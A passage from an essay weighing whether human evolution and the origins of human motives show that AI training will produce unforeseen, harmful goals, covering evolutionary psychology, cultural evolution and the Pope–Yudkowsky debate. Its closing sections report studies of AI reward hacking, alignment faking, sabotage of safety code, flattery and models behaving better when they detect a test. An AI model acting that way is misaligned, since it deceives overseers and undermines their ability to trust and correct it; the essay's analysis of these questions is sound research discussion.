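In *Human cooperation shows the distinctive signatures of adaptations to small-scale social life*, Tooby and Cosmides (2016) reply that a mechanism can work on a much larger scale than the one it evolved for. Eyes that evolved to see things a few miles away can also see the stars. Similarly, an ability to trade favours within a band of foragers can support a world economy, as long as each person's role makes sense to a forager's mind. They point out that states which tried to base production on general benevolence,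 such as the Soviet Union, failed badly and had to fall back on threats and hierarchy.

Critics also argue that the games make people look kinder than they are, because players can often only be generous or do nothing. When players could take money as well as give it, they stopped giving. When onlookers could reward unfairness as well as punish it, average punishment fell almost to zero. The Hadza experiment, which also allowed taking, supports this criticism.

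Some generosity could also be an evolved response to uncertainty. Suppose that helping a stranger costs $c$ now and that, if the two meet again, the relationship will be worth $b$. Helping pays on average whenever

$$qb > c$$

where $q$ is the chance of meeting again. If $b$ is ten times $c$, it pays to help even when there is only an 11% chance of another meeting. Selection could therefore make people generous to some strangers whom they will never see again. Andrew Delton, Tooby, Cosmides and others found in simulations that this kind of generosity does evolve.

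But this explanation predicts the wrong pattern across societies. People in small communities meet the same partners repeatedly, so they should be especially inclined to treat a partner as someone they will see again. Henrich and colleagues found lower offers in communities with little trade, and they ask why offers vary so much if they come directly from a shared psychology. Tooby and Cosmides can answer that foragers have good reason to distrust anonymous strangers, and that regular trade makes the same evolved mechanisms more trusting. The variation would then be evoked culture. This answer is reasonable and compatible with Rustagi's results, but the children of immigrants show that not all such variation is evoked.

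Their strongest historical point is that institutions that had taken a thousand years to develop in France disappeared within a thousand days of 1789, too fast for competition between groups to explain. They attribute such changes to people looking for allies who will support norms that serve their own interests. But norms can also change quickly when people copy the prestigious or the majority, so the French Revolution is evidence against slow group selection, not against cultural transmission in general.

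Group competition may still matter over longer periods. Peter Turchin and Thomas Currie, responding to the same article by Richerson, describe a simulation in which cooperative norms spread only because they helped groups win wars. Its results matched the locations of large empires over 3,000 years fairly well. This is some evidence about why certain institutions survived, but an empire can grow because its subjects obey, even if their motives stay the same.

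### Inborn ways of acquiring values

Carruthers combines parts of both views. He thinks much of people's specialised inborn equipment exists to help them acquire the local culture. In a small band, someone who broke the rules risked gossip, losing partners, and eventually exile or violence. Pretending to share the group's values would have been tiring, and others would often have seen through it. Selection therefore favoured people who came to value the norms for their own sake. Carruthers follows other researchers in calling the resulting faculty "norm psychology". It enables people to identify what the group requires, and makes them want to comply and to punish those who don't.

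Carruthers himself proposes that this wanting arises from beliefs about what is good. People enjoy a wine more when they believe it is expensive, and a placebo can reduce pain because the patient expects it to. In both cases the belief affects the brain's reward networks as well as what people report. Carruthers suggests that children acquire values in the same way. A girl sees that everyone around her admires a certain dance, comes to believe that it is good, and then enjoys it. Approval from others later strengthens the enjoyment.

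Carruthers finds support in the fact that after people choose between two things they like equally, they like the chosen one more. This happens even in people with severe amnesia, who soon forget what they chose, and in toddlers who chose without seeing the options. He thinks people observe their own choice, infer that the chosen thing must be better, and come to feel that it is. He admits nobody has tested this explanation.

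The proposal is attractive because one mechanism could account for a taste for chillies, a style of dress and a horror of breaking a fast. But it requires a large step from making wine taste slightly better to producing values that people will die for. Heyes has argued in later work that general learning and cultural influence can explain normative thinking without an inborn norm psychology. The two accounts differ on how much of the psychology is inherited, but in both, people get their values from other people.

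### A second kind of selection

Cultural evolution is consistent with Premise 1, that selection favours genes by a single criterion. But it doesn't follow that this criterion is the only source of human desires, as the godshatter essay also claims. Price's equation, Grafen's starting point, applies to norms as well as genes. For a gene, the fitness $w_i$ counts a person's offspring. For a norm, it counts the people who learn the norm from that person. A schoolteacher with one child and a thousand former pupils has low fitness by the first count but may have very high fitness by the second, and a celibate abbot can score even higher on the second. So at least two selective processes have shaped what people want, and they can favour opposite desires.

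Genes still have some control. Ancestors who copied admired people presumably left more children on average than those who didn't, or the tendency to copy would not have spread. In this sense premise 2 can accommodate culture, because "people around me value this" was a cue that correlated with fitness. But the cue is unusual because it can lead people to almost anything, whereas sweetness leads them to sugar. Carruthers notes that norms can sustain even child sacrifice and genital cutting once people punish those who refuse to take part.

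Culture is a bigger problem for premise 3. If people have one inborn capacity to acquire norms, or only the general abilities that Heyes describes, they can develop any number of motives without a separate mechanism for each. Defenders of premise 3 can reply that culture mostly teaches people how to get what they already want. The boy who longs to make a pilgrimage may want approval, company or relief from the fear of death. This must often be true, and it is hard to rule out in any particular case. But some people keep a fast when they are alone and hungry, or give up having children for a religious vocation, and it seems forced to say that they are only pursuing food, sex and status indirectly.

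Natural selection may in time favour people who resist small-family norms, because they have so many more children than people who follow them. But in some of the models that Colleran reviews, selection might never catch up, because people invent and copy new ways of life that compete with raising children, and they do so faster than genes can respond.

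## Whether the conclusion about AI survives

Writers on AI draw two conclusions from the godshatter story and often shift from one to the other. The weaker conclusion is that optimizing a system for a criterion doesn't necessarily give it that criterion as a goal. The stronger one is that training an AI will probably give it many unforeseen goals that are bad for humans.

The weak conclusion is only that something can happen, so a single case is enough to prove it. Natural selection is such a case, since it favoured genes by inclusive fitness but produced people who use contraception. Hardly anyone in the debate disputes this, and one contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, a discussion on LessWrong, calls evolution "a perfectly fine example" of the point and adds that others would work too.

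The strong conclusion is about how likely something is, and one case is poor evidence of that. Suppose someone starts with no opinion about how often attempts to instil a goal fail. By Laplace's rule of succession, after $f$ failures in $n$ attempts, they should put the chance that the next attempt fails at

$$\frac{f+1}{n+2}$$

If human evolution counts as one attempt and one failure, the chance that an AI will want something other than its training objective is 2/3, well short of Yudkowsky's near-certainty about AI. What the AI wants instead might also be harmless. Counting other animals as further attempts would not help much, because they could not have grasped inclusive fitness.

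### The argument in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

The central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They make the evolution argument in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", in reply to a natural idea described in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* that if developers keep selecting AIs that respond in a friendly way, they should end up with friendly AIs. They expect the link between an AI's training and what it ends up caring about to be "complicated, unpredictable to engineers in advance, and possibly not predictable in principle".

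The economist Robin Hanson lists some of their examples in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* on Overcoming Bias. Someone who knew only about natural selection would have found it very hard to predict that people would like ice cream, contraception and sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener, or that peacocks would like enormous tails. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that the gap between what people pursued and what was good for them was once small but grew large when they got better technology. He expects the helpfulness of today's AIs to break down in a similar way.

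The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how this might happen during training. Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each of the network's numbers slightly in whichever direction improves the network's score. Yudkowsky and Soares think this tends to strengthen whatever produces better behaviour soonest, which may be a crude impulse. They compare such an impulse to a squirrel's instinct to hoard nuts, which helps the squirrel survive the winter even if it doesn't know that the nuts will feed it later. They suggest that chatbots acquired an impulse to flatter because flattery was well received in training, and that the impulse persists even when the user is losing touch with reality.

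They also say that helping people and getting people to say they have been helped look the same in the training data. But flattery is a poor parallel to godshatter. Suppose that people compare 1,000 pairs of answers. In 950 pairs they prefer the more helpful answer, which is also the more pleasing one, and in the other 50 they prefer a pleasing answer that is wrong. A model that always gives the more helpful answer will match their preferences in 950 pairs, while one that always gives the more pleasing answer will match them in all 1,000. Training will favour the second model, which has learned its training objective extremely well but goes wrong because that objective differs from what the developers wanted.

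Evolution has no equivalent of this failure, because natural selection had no designer who wanted something other than fitness. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes the related objection that evolution is not a person and has no goals. This doesn't affect the weak conclusion, since fitness can stand in for a training objective whether or not anyone intended it. It matters more to the strong conclusion, because to call an AI's goals bad, we have to compare them with what people want, and the godshatter story contains no such comparison.

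### Four accounts of human motives, two conclusions

The weak conclusion holds on every account of human motives in this debate, because on all of them hardly anyone sets out to spread their genes. The strong conclusion depends much more on which account is true.

If Tooby and Cosmides are right that human motives are specialised adaptations, the first four premises stand unchanged. This provides the best support for the strong conclusion's claim about the number of goals. Companies train AI agents on many kinds of task, with different tests of success for code, mathematics and conversation. If separate problems with separate standards of success produce separate motives, agents might end up with many motives. But this account also makes motives easier to predict. Lieberman and her colleagues, for example, predicted which childhood experiences would strengthen the aversion to incest. If AI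 motives were specialised in the same way, a developer with a list of the training tasks could predict quite a lot about them.

If many motives are by-products, that undermines premise 2's claim that motives respond to ancestral signs of fitness, and premise 3's inference from many motives to many mechanisms. But it supports the strong conclusion's claim about unpredictability, since a side effect can be almost anything. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on by-products themselves in *Human Values Are Contingent*, another part of their supplement. They guess that sympathy began as a by-product when early humans learned to predict one another by using their own brains as a model, in effect pretending to be the other person. The pretence would have affected their own feelings, which would explain why people wince when a rock lands on someone else's toe.

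Yudkowsky and Soares use the story to argue that an AI will lack sympathy. A neural network has no human body or brain to use as a model, so it has to learn about people from the outside. That is plausible, but the story also shows that an unforeseen by-product can be one of the best things about a species. By-products make an AI's goals harder to predict, but not more likely to be bad. Yudkowsky and Soares need a separate argument to show that bad goals are likely, which is that very few of the goals an AI might have would leave room for humans.

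The strong conclusion is weakened most if people learn their values from a few simple rewards. Premise 3 then becomes a claim only about rewards, and premise 4 becomes doubtful. Developers choose both an AI's rewards and most of its experience, which natural selection never did for any child. If values develop from rewarded experience, as shard theory holds, developers have considerable control over an AI's values. How much control they have depends on whether simple rewards are enough to produce kindness. If Byrnes is right that people also need special social drives, a developer who leaves those drives out should expect something like an intelligent sociopath, and the strong conclusion regains most of the support it lost. An Asterisk article on Byrnes's theory predicts that some of the most useful ideas for AI alignment will come from studying how the brain's inborn part trains the rest.

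Cultural evolution adds a process that premises 1 and 2 leave out, and it weakens premise 3. It again strengthens the part of the strong conclusion that concerns unpredictability. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the end of slavery in most of the world. They think the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God played a real part in it, and that this belief spread partly because it moved Christians to send out missionaries. Nobody who studied apes on the savannah could have predicted that. They also observe that people differ a lot in their values, which an engineer who wanted a repeatable result would take as a bad sign. This is less worrying for AI, because a company can run millions of copies of one network. The copies may still behave differently in different situations, but they don't have different upbringings as people do.

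Culture might also be a reason for optimism, if an AI can acquire human norms from human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it can. They say that history shaped human values through the details of human brains, and that a different species would have responded differently to every event.

### Pope's objection to premise 5

Premise 5, that training an AI resembles natural selection in the relevant respect, has drawn more criticism than the other four. The best-known criticism is Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which won a first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. Soares uses "sharp left turn" to mean a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour does not.

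Pope argues that evolution worked on two levels. Selection adjusted genomes, and each genome built a brain that learned for a lifetime and then died, taking nearly everything it had learned with it. If a brain updates itself twice a second for a 20-year generation, it makes

$$2 \times 86{,}400 \times 365 \times 20 \approx 1.26 \text{ billion}$$

updates for each single step that selection takes. Once people could pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learned, culture moved about 100,000 times faster than the genes, and selection had no chance to keep up. AI developers don't work like this. Gradient descent changes the network itself, step after step, and the developers can stop at any point to see how it is behaving.

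In the godshatter story, selection trained people on the savannah, and they misbehaved once they were in a modern environment with ice cream. Pope rejects this description because no individual moved from one environment to the other. Ancient and modern people are more like two training runs of the same learning system on different data. A child today who eats ice cream gets a reward from it and learns to like it, so she wants what her own training rewarded.

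His earlier post, *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), adds that selection could never have made people value inclusive fitness. Selection acts on differences between individuals, and no ancestral human had the concept of inclusive fitness, so none could have valued it more than others did. This is close to what Tooby and Cosmides argued in 1990. The argument does not carry over to AI, because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about honesty, kindness and what its developers want before they begin to reward any of it. Pope gave human learning about 60% of the weight in his thinking on how goals arise from training, and evolution about 4%. He later shifted much of the weight towards experiments on AI systems.

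He is right about the mechanism, and this seriously weakens premise 5 as Yudkowsky and Soares state it. But his claim that evolution provides "no evidence" is too strong. Pope compares evolution to a car company run by insane clowns who used landmines as hubcaps, and says that other car makers have nothing to learn from its explosions. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that this standard would rule out nearly every historical comparison, since someone can usually explain a past case by details that won't recur. Evolution also remains a good example of the weak conclusion, whatever the mechanism.

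AI companies also do something a little like selection. They train a model, test it, and keep or change their methods for the next one. Natural selection comes in degrees. *The Selfish Machine* describes how the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith ranks cases from typical to marginal, with computer viruses near the margin because the most infectious ones spread but often don't mutate. But since AI developers choose what to favour, several critics prefer a comparison with breeding, as in *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*. Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training models from human feedback, argued in 2022 that if people bred humans for friendliness, the resulting humans would quite likely be friendly across the whole range of present human behaviour. He thought that if careful and friendly people ran the programme, it might fail only at levels of ability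 far above ours.

In 1959, Dmitry Belyaev and Lyudmila Trut began breeding silver foxes in Siberia, letting only the tamest reproduce. By the sixth generation, some pups whined for attention and licked the experimenters. These foxes seem to like people, which is very close to what the breeders were selecting for. But Yudkowsky and Soares worry about creatures that can invent things that would put their friendliness to a new test, which foxes can't do.

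They also have a reply to both Pope and the breeders. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they accept that gradient descent adjusts every part of a network directly and argue that this makes matters worse. Among our ancestors, it paid to look like a good friend. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection took the simpler course of building people who really were good friends. A network has room for the guide. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up two bytes each in the usual format, so the ratio is

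$$\frac{405 \times 10^9 \times 2}{750 \times 10^6} = 1{,}080$$

This idea is interesting, but there is little to support it. A network with room for a thousand rules about when to lie also has room for a thousand about when to be tactful, and the argument doesn't show which of them training would produce. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that gradient descent still has some bias towards simple solutions. The idea also gives evolution an odd role in their case. They treat its failure to copy its criterion into people's minds as a guide to AI, but treat the friendship and honesty it produced as a special case. This is consistent, because they have reasons for treating the two results differently, but those reasons are about gradient descent and would be just as strong without the comparison to evolution.

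### People do not simply want reward

If Pope is right that a lifetime of learning is a better comparison than evolution, then the brain's reward signals correspond to an AI's training objective. Pope concedes that people do not simply want those signals either. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, he imagines a button that would give someone the greatest possible reward but kill a beloved relative, and most people would not press it. The weak conclusion therefore also holds on the critics' preferred comparison, with billions of people as cases instead of a single evolutionary history.

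Byrnes has reformulated the worry on this basis. He agrees with Pope that evolution is too unlike AI training to teach us much about it, and in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) he replaces it with a thought experiment about a minor goddess called Ev. A hundred thousand years ago, Ev designs humans to have high inclusive fitness. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, a dislike of injury, a taste for sugar and other sensible rewards. She tests them in Africa, finds that they do well, and goes away. Although she chose every reward herself, she is surprised when she returns in 2025 to find people who care passionately about the position of Jupiter, take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

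The surprises have a pattern. Few individuals simply chase reward, but Byrnes says that whole cultures, given enough time and technology, drift towards things that trigger the inborn rewards more directly, such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl. He worries that people will drift from friendship to artificial companions in the same way. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, he treats desires that match the reward function too closely as a separate danger, because an AI with such desires would exploit every flaw in that function. One remedy he considers is to stop updating the AI's desires at some point.

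The story of Ev gives the strong conclusion less support than the godshatter story seems to. Ev would have got a good deal right, because people still like sugar, avoid injury and love their friends. Pope argued similarly in a 2022 post that someone who grew up with dogs and loves them would be very unlikely to wipe dogs out if they became enormously powerful. On this comparison, training leads to goals that nobody foresees in detail but that remain recognisably connected to what it rewarded.

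Jacob Cannell goes further in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, arguing that human intelligence has been a huge success by the standard of copying human genes. If intelligent species often became too clever to reproduce, we should expect to find the ruins of others that did, and we don't. That is weak evidence, because human-level intelligence may be very rare. Byrnes raises a different problem. If people replace their DNA with an artificial molecule that resists cancer, Ev might be pleased or horrified, depending on whether she cared about DNA in particular. Either aim would have led her to design the same humans. Similarly, an AI developer may care about a distinction that made no difference during training.

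Ev also did not try to supervise her creation, whereas developers can test a model in many artificial situations, look inside it, watch it at work and retrain it. Byrnes calls this an important point, but he answers that an AI able to invent new technology will have options that no tester thought of, and that some developers will be careless. Both are good reasons to worry, but neither is based on how human motives arose.

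### Whether human text passes on human motives

Evolution gave humans rewards but no body of writing to learn from, whereas a modern AI starts by learning to predict an enormous quantity of human writing. Pope thinks models get their values and goals much more from such data than from their design. If he is right, an AI might acquire human motives along with human language, and its goals would then not be alien.

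Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an actor need not become the character. A model can learn what drunk people say without getting drunk, and what loyal friends say without being loyal. They compare a language model to someone shut in a box with trillions of examples of conversation between two very alien creatures and trillions of hours to work out what comes next. That person would need intelligence to solve the puzzle, but wouldn't have to want what the creatures want.

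This is correct for predicting text, but companies then reward the model for answering as one particular character, a helpful assistant. Some evidence suggests that, to play that part for long periods, the model draws on what it learned from text about people. According to *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference*, Taylor and colleagues (2025) trained models to exploit flaws in the scoring of harmless tasks, such as writing poetry, and some of these models then produced fantasies about setting up dictatorships. Nothing in a poetry exercise rewards an interest in dictatorship. But in human writing, people who cheat are often bad in other ways too, so a model that has learned to cheat may start playing its character as a villain.

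So a model seems to learn many characters from text, and later training affects which of them it plays. If it consistently acts on a character's motives, it may not matter much whether it "really" has them. But human motives include ambition and a love of dominance, which, as a commenter on *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* points out, would be dangerous in a very powerful machine. Learning from text is also a kind of cultural transmission that nobody fully controls. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and Pope, who is generally optimistic, thinks the long-term effects of this are harder to predict.

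### Evidence from trained systems

Several critics have asked why the argument needs evolution at all, now that there are AI systems to study. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls the book's central step from evolution to AI "barely justified", and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects to the book's reliance on parables. In *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue, an optimist hears that there is empirical evidence for doom. She hopes for research on how gradient descent behaves, and is dismayed to get the familiar example of human evolution instead.

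There is now some evidence of that kind. In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program quit and report success before its tests have run. The researchers took a model that had learned to predict text, told it about such tricks, and trained it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also started doing things the training had never rewarded. In half of its responses on one test, it reasoned about pretending to share its developers' aims, and in 12% of trials it sabotaged code meant for safety research.

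The researchers then changed one thing, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz admits that the remedy sounds insane. He still expects it to work on more capable models, but not on sufficiently advanced ones.

In the experiment, the same rewarded behaviour led to very different conduct in other situations, depending on what the model had read about the behaviour. Human evolution offers no such comparison, because nobody can rerun it with one condition changed. Animals receive no explanation from natural selection, so the godshatter account doesn't suggest that one might matter. The experiment doesn't show how often such problems arise in ordinary training, because the researchers deliberately taught the model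 about the tricks.

The cheating looks almost like the reverse of godshatter. People show almost no interest in their genetic fitness, which natural selection favors, whereas the model in this experiment learned to raise its score without doing the task.

Suppose some AI agents broke into other computers to find out how a test was scored. They might want a high score for its own sake, or they might only want to complete the task and see the scoring as useful information. Either way, they could do serious harm by pursuing their criterion too hard. Someone reasoning from the comparison with evolution would look for the opposite problem, an AI that ignores its criterion and pursues something else.

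Other results show developers instilling the behaviour they intended. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, reported on an attempt to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. They trained o3, an OpenAI model, to read a short set of principles against covert action and reason about them before acting. In tests across 26 kinds of situation that differed from its training, covert actions fell from 13% of trials to 0.4%.

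The o3 result bears on the strong conclusion more directly than anything in human evolution, since it measures how far a chosen principle carries over to new circumstances. Natural selection involved no attempt to teach a principle, so it provides no evidence about how often such attempts succeed. But the models sometimes identified their situation as a test, and the researchers found that they behaved better when they did. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model judges that nobody is checking. Natural selection has no such weakness, because everything an animal does that affects its reproduction counts.
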